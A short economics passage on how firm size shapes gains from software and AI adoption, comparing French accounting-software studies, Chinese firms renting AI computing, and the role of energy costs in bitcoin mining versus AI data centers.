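Both French cases include software for accounts and customer records. Large firms benefited most when each firm had to buy and maintain the systems the software ran on, while small firms gained more when they could rent it. This suggests that how firms obtain a technology can matter as much as its price, although the comparison is not a clean test because the studies measure different outcomes in different years.

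Renting computing removes only the costs that the seller can spread across many customers. In China, firms could rent computing for AI as easily as for a website, yet large firms gained in the industries most exposed to AI. They had data and specialists that a small firm could not get from a cloud company. Small firms can now buy some of that expertise by paying per token to use a language model. But large firms are more likely to keep their advantage where a firm still has to prepare its own records and redesign its work.

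Cheap power can change much by itself only if energy is a large share of costs. In bitcoin mining the share was 80%, so cheap power could decide which miners stayed in business. In new AI data centers it is 7%, which is too small to have a similar effect. Even in bitcoin mining, cheap power had more influence over where the machines were than over who controlled them.
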